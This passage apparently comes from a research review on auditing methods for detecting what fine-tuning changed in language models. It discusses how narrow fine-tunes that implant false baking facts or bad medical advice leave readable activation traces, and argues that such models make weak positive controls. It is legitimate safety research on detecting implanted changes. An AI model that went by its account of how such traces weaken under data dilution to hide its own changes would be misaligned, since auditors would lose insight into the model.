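### Why narrow fine-tuning makes an easy test

To find out how often a method misses a change, researchers need positive controls, which they usually create by fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) shows that changes made this way are unusually easy to detect.

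The study covers 33 such models, including some trained on false facts about baking and others on bad medical advice. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average differences into related words and also used them to steer the model. Steering alone could make the baking model produce something like its training documents. The researchers then gave these results to a language model acting as an investigator, which could also send five prompts to both versions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An investigator without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

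The traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training example is about baking, the model can lower its training error by representing baking all the time. Removing the average difference made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents, but it made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

The same method found little or no trace of broad chat training, which covers many subjects. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow fine-tuning data also weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no investigator averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the general subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, which may partly explain the weaker traces.

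Success on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore poor evidence that a method would find an unexpected side effect of alignment training, which uses varied data and pursues several objectives at once. Kocher and colleagues tested their method on harder cases, in which the fine-tuning data was mixed with up to twice as much unrelated text. It consistently found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did, so at least one method can still work when the data is diluted. But each of these models still had a single implanted subject, and the researchers knew what it was.

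The comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 2B avoid this objection because those models had ordinary, broad post-training. But nobody has a complete record of what that training changed, so nobody can calculate how many changes the methods missed. A fairer test would add several known changes of different sizes to a full post-training run, without telling the investigators what they are, and count how many each method recovers.
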